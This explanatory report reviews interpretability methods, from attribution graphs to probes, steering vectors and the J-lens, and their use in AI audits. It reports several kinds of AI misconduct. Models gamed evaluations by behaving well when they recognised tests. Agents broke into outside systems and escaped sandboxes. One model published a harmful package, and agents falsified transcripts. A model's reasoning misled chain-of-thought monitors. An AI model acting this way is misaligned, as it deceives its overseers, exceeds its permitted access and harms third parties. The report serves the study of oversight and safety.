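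Hanna and Ameisen found a different pattern in Qwen-3 14B, which began the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of a line became active later and helped produce the rhyme. A trace of rhyming in one model is therefore weak evidence of how another model rhymes. The study included only couplets that the model had completed with a rhyme, so it shows how the model succeeds but not how often.

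### Results in other models

Researchers had traced behaviours in small models for years before attribution graphs existed. A well-known example from 2023 is the circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes a sentence about two people with the right name. Tasks like this suit tracing because they have one-word answers and prompts that follow a template. Tan, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) that most interpretability work on language models has kept to toy settings, short inputs or tightly constrained templates.

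Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind contributed to the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues. Several groups had rebuilt the attribution graph method, applied it to open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and reproduced many of the original findings. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on Anthropic's private model or software.

The results were more modest than those for Haiku, though the review gives no success rate. The graphs generally made sense but had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret. Many had too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. The mechanisms were also often less "exciting", partly because small models can do less.

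A trace can look successful and still miss the general mechanism. Earlier research found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition instead show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders break up the geometric structure because their training does not reward preserving it.

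Studies from 2026 apply tracing to larger models, but often on familiar tasks. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues applied neuron tracing to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, using questions about state capitals and prompts that lead to harmful medical advice. Patel and colleagues also tested their automatic annotation on capitals, where tracing was already known to work. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* limits its claims to short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B, and excludes long chains of reasoning and adversarial text.

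Work on longer outputs usually traces only selected parts. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for chosen tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines them into one graph per sentence. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graphs to infer whether code written by Gemma 2 2B is correct, but skips prompts longer than 550 characters (roughly 90 English words).

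Tan and colleagues handled much longer inputs by using a simpler kind of graph. Their method starts from the difference in score between a wrong token and a better one, then works backwards to find which earlier parts of the model contributed to it. Each node is the whole residual stream at one layer and position, rather than a single feature, so they did not need to train a transcoder and could study AI agents' transcripts averaging over 12,000 tokens. But these nodes show where information passed through the model, not which concept it represented.

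| Study | Model | Behaviour | Prompt length | How the researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, case studies | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ten behaviours | A sentence to a brief exchange | Own judgement, then interventions |
| Lindsey and colleagues, joint review | GPT-2 and open models of up to 4B | Mostly simpler behaviours | Not stated | Comparison with earlier findings |
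| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Rhyming | A couplet | Reading the circuits and testing features |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Rhyming | 20 to 32 tokens in the main tests | Change in the rhyme after an intervention |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Naming capitals | One sentence | Presence of the expected intermediate step |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B | Naming capitals, harmful medical advice | One sentence for capitals | How well descriptions predicted neurons' roles |
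| *CodeCircuit* | Gemma 2 2B | Writing correct code | Up to 550 characters | Comparison with labels for correct code |
| Tan and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | Mistakes on four benchmarks | Averages from 54 to 12,374 tokens | Two researchers' reading of the results |

These studies vary widely in prompt length, prompt difficulty and standard of success. Finding an expected feature, such as one for Texas, is much easier than discovering an unknown mechanism and confirming it by intervention.

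### Why a quarter of prompts is not a quarter of behaviours

The estimate from Lindsey and colleagues covers only prompts that they chose. Ameisen and colleagues likewise describe their method as a way to study "prompts of interest". This selection could make the estimated success rate too high if researchers avoid long or messy prompts on which they expect the method to fail, or too low if they skip easy prompts. A graph that shows a model copying a word from the previous line, for example, could be nearly complete and still offer no satisfying insight.

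Satisfying insight is also a subjective standard. The researchers labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of interventions, which helped stop them from adjusting the labels to fit the results, but they did not publish a fixed rule for what counts as satisfying. Their view that the traces revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed is also subjective, because they did not register their guesses in advance or run a blinded comparison.

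Each graph explains only one token, while a behaviour often involves many. For the jailbreak, the researchers built separate graphs for "BOMB", for the words "make a bomb" and for the "However" that began the refusal, and found different mechanisms at these stages. If three graphs each had an independent one-in-four chance of success, all three would succeed only 1.6% of the time. Real chances are unlikely to be independent, but the success rate for single tokens can still be much higher than for whole responses.

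The number of traced behaviours also depends on whether one counts separately those that share part of a mechanism, as answering sums and predicting the date of a citation do in Haiku. The model's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it had to predict the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

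No one appears to have published a success rate for attribution graphs on randomly drawn prompts. Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for 200 harmful requests from a public benchmark, but used them to find features that often influence refusals, rather than to count how many refusals they could explain. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for Wikipedia snippets, but these don't provide a rate either, because they had filtered out snippets with highly predictable next words and reviewed only ten of the graphs themselves.

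Tan and colleagues provide the closest substitute. They collected 926 mistakes on four benchmarks, using all the tasks from one and random samples from the other three. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on course. They found a suitable pair for about 21% of the mistakes overall. The share was 17% for mistakes by AI agents, about 20% in coding, 21% in following instructions and 41% in mathematics.

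These percentages are the share of mistakes the researchers could analyse, not the share they explained. In three of the benchmarks, most of the analysed mistakes had a visible cause, often that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. For example, Qwen3-0.6B used a comma after a user had forbidden commas, and the analysis showed that the word "commas" had not made the model less likely to use one. A substantial share of the mathematical mistakes were unexplained. In one, the model correctly began writing 1.0175²⁰ as 1.4, but chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit.

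The 21% and the one-quarter figure measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. Tan and colleagues studied only mistakes, used a different kind of graph and excluded any mistake they could not get the model to recover from. A looser rule would have let them analyse more cases, but the results would probably have been less clear.

It would be feasible to estimate directly how often tracing with attribution graphs succeeds. Researchers could draw 100 prompts at random from ordinary use, pick the token to trace by a fixed rule and decide in advance what counts as success, such as correctly predicting the effect of an intervention. At one to two hours each, reading the graphs would take 100 to 200 hours, plus time for the interventions. If 25 traces succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 18% to 34%. The sample would still provide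 little information about rare behaviours, because a random sample of 100 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in a thousand.

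## How much tracing is done on deployed models

Lindsey and colleagues traced ten behaviours in a released model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but this was research on short prompts. A developer checking a new model before release, or investigating why a model misbehaved, may have thousands of transcripts to examine, some covering many hours of work. Developers mostly do this with methods that read or change a model's activations without explaining the whole computation. No developer appears to have published how many responses from its released models it has traced in full.

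The evidence comes mainly from incident reports and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, but that may partly reflect how much Anthropic publishes, so this focus is weak evidence about how much internal work other developers do.

### What the cheaper methods read

The simplest of these methods is the probe. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as deception, and record the model's activations on them. They then fit a weight for each number in the activation. On new text, the probe calculates

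p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w and b are the fitted values, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model computes x anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For Gemma 2 2B it takes 2,304 multiplications per token, about a millionth of what the model itself performs.

A probe finds only the property it was trained to find, and it can also learn the wrong thing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

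A steering vector changes the activations instead of reading them. One way to make one is to run the model on two prompts that differ in a single respect, then subtract one activation from the other. To suppress the concept, researchers subtract a multiple of the resulting vector v while the model runs:

x′ = x − αv

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, and the number α sets its strength. It needs only another run of the model, with no backward passes, so researchers can repeat a whole set of safety tests while steering the model. If the behaviour changes, the direction probably influences it, but the experiment doesn't show which components carried the effect.

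The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates activations into words. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in a research paper that Bergmann calls "book-length" (*What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, 2026). A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here measures how a small change in an activation affects later computation. Averaging these tables over many token positions produces one matrix for each layer. Multiplying a new activation by its layer's matrix gives a readout of the concepts the activation represents. The matrices are computed once, in advance, so reading a new transcript takes no backward passes.

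Averaging also introduces errors, because some token positions have very noisy derivatives. In October 2026, Anthropic described a new version, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that in practice mostly discard the bad clusters. It more reliably found the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

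On the Dallas prompt, a lens could in principle show "Texas" at a middle layer, but not that "Dallas" produced it or that "Austin" depended on it. An attribution graph is meant to show these connections.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions can express more than a list of words, but the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions, so researchers have to check the descriptions by other means.

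| Method | What it gives | Work for a new transcript | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one chosen property | One small calculation per token | How the property arose and whether the model used it |
| Steering vector | The effect of adding or removing one concept | Another run of the model | Which steps carried the effect |
| Jacobian lens | Concepts present at each layer | One matrix multiplication per activation | How the concepts affected one another |
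| Natural language autoencoder | A written description of an activation | Writing a text for each activation | Whether the description is right, and what the model did with the information |
| Attribution graph | Influences between features | About 100 backward passes per token, then hours of reading | Why attention went where it did, and anything in error nodes |

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

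Anthropic first used mechanistic interpretability tools in its pre-release evaluations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. This case shows that a method can be useful without a circuit trace.

Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and Nanda and colleagues say it was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. So the tests could no longer show how it would behave when it believed a situation was real.

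Anthropic's researchers looked for internal signs of this evaluation awareness. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that features related to evaluations became active more often over the course of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that such features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

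The researchers then used steering vectors to suppress the model's awareness that it might be in a test. Some vectors came from sparse autoencoder features and others from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduced a scenario as fiction and one that introduced it as real. With steering, the model mentioned the possibility of a test less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Nanda and colleagues put the rate of misalignment with steering at roughly 8%. Despite years of research on sparse autoencoders, their features did not beat the best vector, which came from a single pair of prompts.

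The rise from 0% to 8% is good evidence that the original result was too favourable. The tests use unusual situations meant to provoke misbehaviour, so 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The steering also removed only part of the awareness, so the rate without any awareness could have been higher.

Steering might also have caused some of the misbehaviour by disturbing parts of the computation unrelated to tests. Nanda and colleagues say that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty in this kind of experiment. One check would be to steer with random vectors of the same strength and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. Transformer also notes that the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so the result does not suggest that Sonnet 4.5 was hiding a malicious goal.

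The researchers could detect and weaken evaluation awareness, but they had not traced how the model recognised a test or how that recognition led to a better-behaved answer. They did not need to know this for their immediate purpose of repairing the tests.

### Audits of later Claude models

Anthropic kept examining model internals in its later audits. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present these findings as case studies and support them with other methods. The case studies show that the behaviour occurred, but not how often.

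Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on white-box analyses, meaning methods that look inside the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of this work, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and found features for concepts such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic then used gradients to identify which features were causally important.

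That method is closer to circuit tracing than the other audit methods are, because it estimates the influence of particular features. But features from a single layer cannot show the chain of steps that produced them.

Other audits report how often an internal state appeared across many transcripts. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, describes one such result from the system card for Claude Fable 5. In coding environments where the model had a high risk of gaming its grader, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, which the model almost never put into words. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example through more hedging, but not the code itself.

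The most systematic use of internal methods appears in the November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for several internal states, including evaluation awareness.

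A score of 1 meant that the state was absent from the readouts. Scores from 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak or that the state had no connection to anything the model did. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readouts connected the state to a particular choice or action. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this level for evaluation awareness:

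| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages do not show how many transcripts the audit covered. They also depend on the judge's opinion that a readout and an action are related, which is weaker evidence than an intervention such as swapping Texas for California in the Dallas prompt.

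Cheema's main criticism is that the card barely estimates how much evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had compared the same model with and without its evaluation awareness suppressed. For Mythos 5.2, the card reports that awareness influenced some choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, but not how much worse the model would have behaved without it.

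### What investigators used after incidents

In 2026, several AI models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Investigators wanted to know what the models had believed during the attacks, which was a strong reason to examine the models' internals.

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the flagged transcripts.

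| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Transcripts in the initial scan | About 481 million |
| Transcripts that Claude reviewed | 9.2 million |
| Runs in the four incidents | 7 |
| Runs in the three incidents that Anthropic assessed in depth | 6 |
| Runs for which Anthropic's summary gives an interpretability finding | 2 |

The two runs make up about one in 240 million of the transcripts searched. Nearly all the others gave Anthropic no reason to look further, but the search relied on text, so it could find only problems that left signs in what the models wrote or did. Anthropic does not say in its summary how many points in the two runs it analysed with interpretability tools.

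In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python code. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic at first accepted this explanation but later said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written. Most of the evidence against the explanation came from behavioural experiments. Researchers restarted the model partway through the transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real, but this did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw individual results from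 the incident without the preceding context.

The interpretability analyses added little. They "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. In another incident, they weakly suggested that an internal research model had rationalised the evidence so that it could continue its task. Anthropic's summary gives no interpretability finding for Claude Opus 4.7, the third model it assessed in depth.

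In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of the nine transcripts in depth and covers the other eight in less detail in a separate chapter.

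Investigators at OpenAI relied much more on what the models had written. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark there escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board.

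Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. OpenAI's own 51-page report did not contain them either. This suggests that neither report describes an analysis of the model's activations, but OpenAI may have done one without reporting it. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. OpenAI did not intend to release this research model, so the case provides little evidence about OpenAI's work on released models.

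METR found that the agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, and it could not rule out having missed better attempts. OpenAI said its current system for monitoring written reasoning was not running at the time but would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Reading what models write can therefore be very useful, even though models can manipulate it.

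### Why demand for internal methods is rising

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, has been the easiest way to monitor an AI agent because anyone can read it. It becomes less useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes growing concern at Anthropic and elsewhere that this will happen as models become more capable.

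Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A model's visible reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors on its three main incidents and found that those reading the chain of thought would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Other safeguards, including classifiers that detect cyberattacks, would have blocked the attack.

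In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

Outside reviewers have also found the overall evidence for safety too weak. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It based this argument partly on its alignment assessment, but acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low".

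In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

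METR describes its review as relatively lightweight, and the review relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but METR says that nothing was redacted and that METR did not change its conclusions. METR's criticism covers Anthropic's evidence as a whole, so it does not show how much the interpretability work contributed.

### Useful tools or full understanding

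Researchers disagree about whether to improve partial methods like these or keep trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues said Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a safety problem and measure progress by results on a related task they can test now.

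The team gave its own work on sparse autoencoders as a reason. It spent much of 2024 on these networks and measured progress by how accurately the networks reproduced activations with few active features, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for them to be useful. When the team tried them on practical tasks, the results were often disappointing. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

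Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends first trying simple methods such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, probing or steering. Their leading example of success is Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 rather than one of a Google Gemini model. When they themselves investigated why models resist being shut down, one useful test was to find a small prompt change that stopped the behaviour.

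They also argue that complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach. The errors in learned features show no sign of disappearing, self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret, and AI agents now carry out long series of actions rather than giving single answers. They still want some of this research to continue as one bet among several, judged by its practical results. Their case depends partly on wanting research to produce useful results within about ten years.

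Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team had previously aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

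Cammarata, who published an argument for readable neurons in October, is more hopeful about detailed understanding. One example is a neuron in an older image-recognition network that responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata argues that it detects a V shape common to both, rather than mixing unrelated concepts as researchers had believed. If many neurons that seem to mix concepts have explanations like this, networks may be easier to understand, and therefore to monitor and control, than researchers had thought.

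The essay attracted both enthusiasm and criticism, according to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. That figure is rough, because there is no agreed way to count a model's inner workings. OpenAI has also shown interest in the approach, and discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

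Much of the disagreement depends on what developers need the methods to do. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports the pragmatic view for problems already noticed, since a simple steering vector exposed a misleading test result. The support is weaker for problems nobody suspects, because researchers had to know about evaluation awareness before they could build a vector to suppress it. A complete account of a network would not have this limitation, but its defenders have not produced one for a model anywhere near the size of deployed ones.

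## Whether a circuit found on some inputs holds on others

A trace is much more useful if it also explains prompts that nobody traced. An auditor who has traced the Dallas prompt would like to assume that the model finds other state capitals the same way. Researchers can test such assumptions by finding a circuit on some prompts and running it on others of the same kind. Most of these tests use task circuits, because their faithfulness is easy to score on a new prompt.

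### What averaging hides

A search for a task circuit usually scores the importance of every connection on each prompt, averages the scores over the dataset and keeps the connections with the largest averages. Averaging makes sense if the model handles every prompt the same way. Suppose instead it uses one mechanism on half the prompts and a different one on the rest. A connection that scores 4 on the first half and 0 on the second averages 2, as does a connection with the opposite pattern. The search keeps both and returns a single circuit that combines the two mechanisms. A connection that scores 4 on one half and −4 on the other averages 0, so the search drops it.

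High faithfulness doesn't rule out such a mixture, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They deliberately mixed addition and entity binding in one dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a particular box. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

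| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task, but the mixed circuit did well on both. The mixed circuit shared 28% of its connections with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake two mechanisms for one.

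Most automated searches add up a connection's scores across all the token positions in a prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this in GPT-2 Small. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Positive and negative scores at different positions cancelled out, which changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%. Using a different sample of prompts changed only 3.9%.

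Haklay and colleagues' method scores each position separately. It uses a language model to divide each prompt into labelled spans so that prompts of different lengths can be compared. For example, "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both count as the subject. They tested the method on three tasks with GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. The new circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer connections than earlier ones. However, every prompt must have the same spans in the same order, so the method can't produce one circuit for freely worded versions of a task.

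### How often one task splits

Rai and colleagues next tested whether prompts for a single task share a mechanism. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. One version of the two-name task has three people, and another has single letters instead of names. For each version, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and kept 200 more for testing.

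Each circuit was then tested on related versions of the same task. A circuit failed to transfer to another version if it was less faithful there than that version's own circuit by more than the measurement noise. The results cover GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
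| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 32% of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, although 172 of the 272 individual transfers (63%) succeeded. These totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs.

The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer could mean that one version uses everything the other does plus more, or that two different mechanisms partly overlap. Some one-way failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that version but only 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the distance between positions increased.

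To find such divisions without labelling the versions, Rai and colleagues add a step before averaging. For each prompt, they record the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total importance. They compress each record to 20 numbers, group similar records with a standard clustering algorithm, and search for a separate circuit in each group.

On a GPT-2 dataset that mixed two tasks, this produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also worked fairly well on the seven pairs of prompt versions whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. All of the two-name prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one version, compared with an expected 50% for random groups. The groups' circuits worked on clearly different versions in four of the seven pairs and showed a weaker division in a fifth. Circuits from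 random groups showed a division in two of the pairs.

For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping. In these single-task experiments, the researchers set the number of groups themselves, because choosing it automatically split the prompts into too many groups. The method can separate some clearly different mechanisms, but it doesn't yet show how many mechanisms a task has.

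### A separate circuit for each prompt

Tracing each prompt separately also avoids averaging. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with a method called ACC++, which works backwards from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head it reaches, it searches for a small set of earlier signals whose removal would stop the head from attending strongly to a particular word. ACC++ therefore traces some of the causes of attention patterns, which attribution graphs treat as fixed, and it needs no replacement model.

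The researchers wrote 3,000 prompts for indirect object identification, with 15 wordings, two orders for the names and 100 examples of each combination. For each of the three models, they traced every prompt the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many connections they shared, taking into account the direction of the signal along each connection. No model used the same circuit for every prompt, but the circuits formed families.

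In GPT-2 Small, circuits divided mainly by whether the prompt named the recipient first ("Mary and John") or the giver first ("John and Mary"). Pythia-160M has a similar size and design, but its circuits divided mainly by wording, and name order had little consistent effect. Gemma 2 2B's circuits divided only weakly by name order or wording. Its circuits for prompts from the same template were hardly more alike than circuits from the dataset as a whole.

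A change in wording that is harmless for one model can matter for another. Franco and colleagues suggest studying one representative circuit per family, the one with the smallest average distance from the others. This could greatly reduce the number of circuits people have to read. But the grouping reflects only how similar the circuits are, so someone would still need to test whether the representative explains the model's behavior on the family's other prompts. In Gemma, it would also be hard to tell a new prompt's family from its template.

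Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used a different search method and found a sharper division among circuits for 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu et al. argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Training models to be sparse did not clearly solve the problem.

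### A known circuit on changed prompts

The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small is a good test case because it came with a simple explanation. According to that explanation, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any that appear twice and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues added the words "Mary was happy" before the final sentence, so that both names appeared twice. Under this explanation, the model should now fail, but it still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time.

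They ran the model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. The scores measure how strongly the model or circuit favored the correct name over the other name.

| Times the correct name appears | Whole model | Original circuit | Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On the changed prompts, the circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain, but this was an artefact of the test. The test replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, which removed the paths that would have signalled the repetition of "Mary". The circuit therefore detected only the repetition of "John" and reliably ruled that name out. In the whole model, both signals get through, which makes the choice harder.

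Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. They found the same 26 components and 110 connections, plus 10 new connections when "Mary" appeared twice and 20 when she appeared three times. The new circuits had a faithfulness of 0.77 and 0.78. The components therefore transferred to the changed prompts, even though the simple explanation of what they do failed there.

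*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) examined whether changes in a circuit accompany changes in accuracy. Sun gave Gemma 2 2B addition problems divided into 64 types by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each type, Sun ranked the model's roughly 79,000 connections by importance, then compared the rankings.

With a minimum correlation of 0.6, the 64 types of addition problem formed about five families. For example, problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. The number of families depends heavily on the correlation cut-off. At 0.4 there was only one family, and near 1 almost every type had its own.

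A change of circuit is not always a bad sign. In another experiment, Sun gave the model phi-1.5 logical expressions made up of "True", "False" and "not". Adding parentheses doesn't change the answer, but it changed the circuit, and performance fell by 40%. When expressions also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a different circuit may be appropriate. The circuit also changed with these expressions, but performance was much more stable.

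### Differences that come from the method

Two circuits can look different even when they come from the same prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, and each solved the task with 100% accuracy with all other connections set to zero. Low overlap between the circuits for two wordings is therefore weak evidence that the model handles them differently. Ordinary searches may vary less, though, because the penalty was meant to produce different circuits.

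Ordinary search settings can also greatly affect which circuit is found. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a search on a Llama model for the circuit that completes a range of years. When the search combined scores and replaced activations differently, the circuit it found had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit, where 1 means identical. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two search methods on six tasks and five models. At the level of attention heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. One of the methods found circuits for different tasks that overlapped more, at 0.56.

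Noise can make a circuit fail even on the prompt it came from. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports cases in which a circuit found on one question did not reproduce the model's answer to that question, but circuits found on randomly chosen paraphrases of it did. Such a failure is therefore weak evidence about whether prompts share a mechanism.

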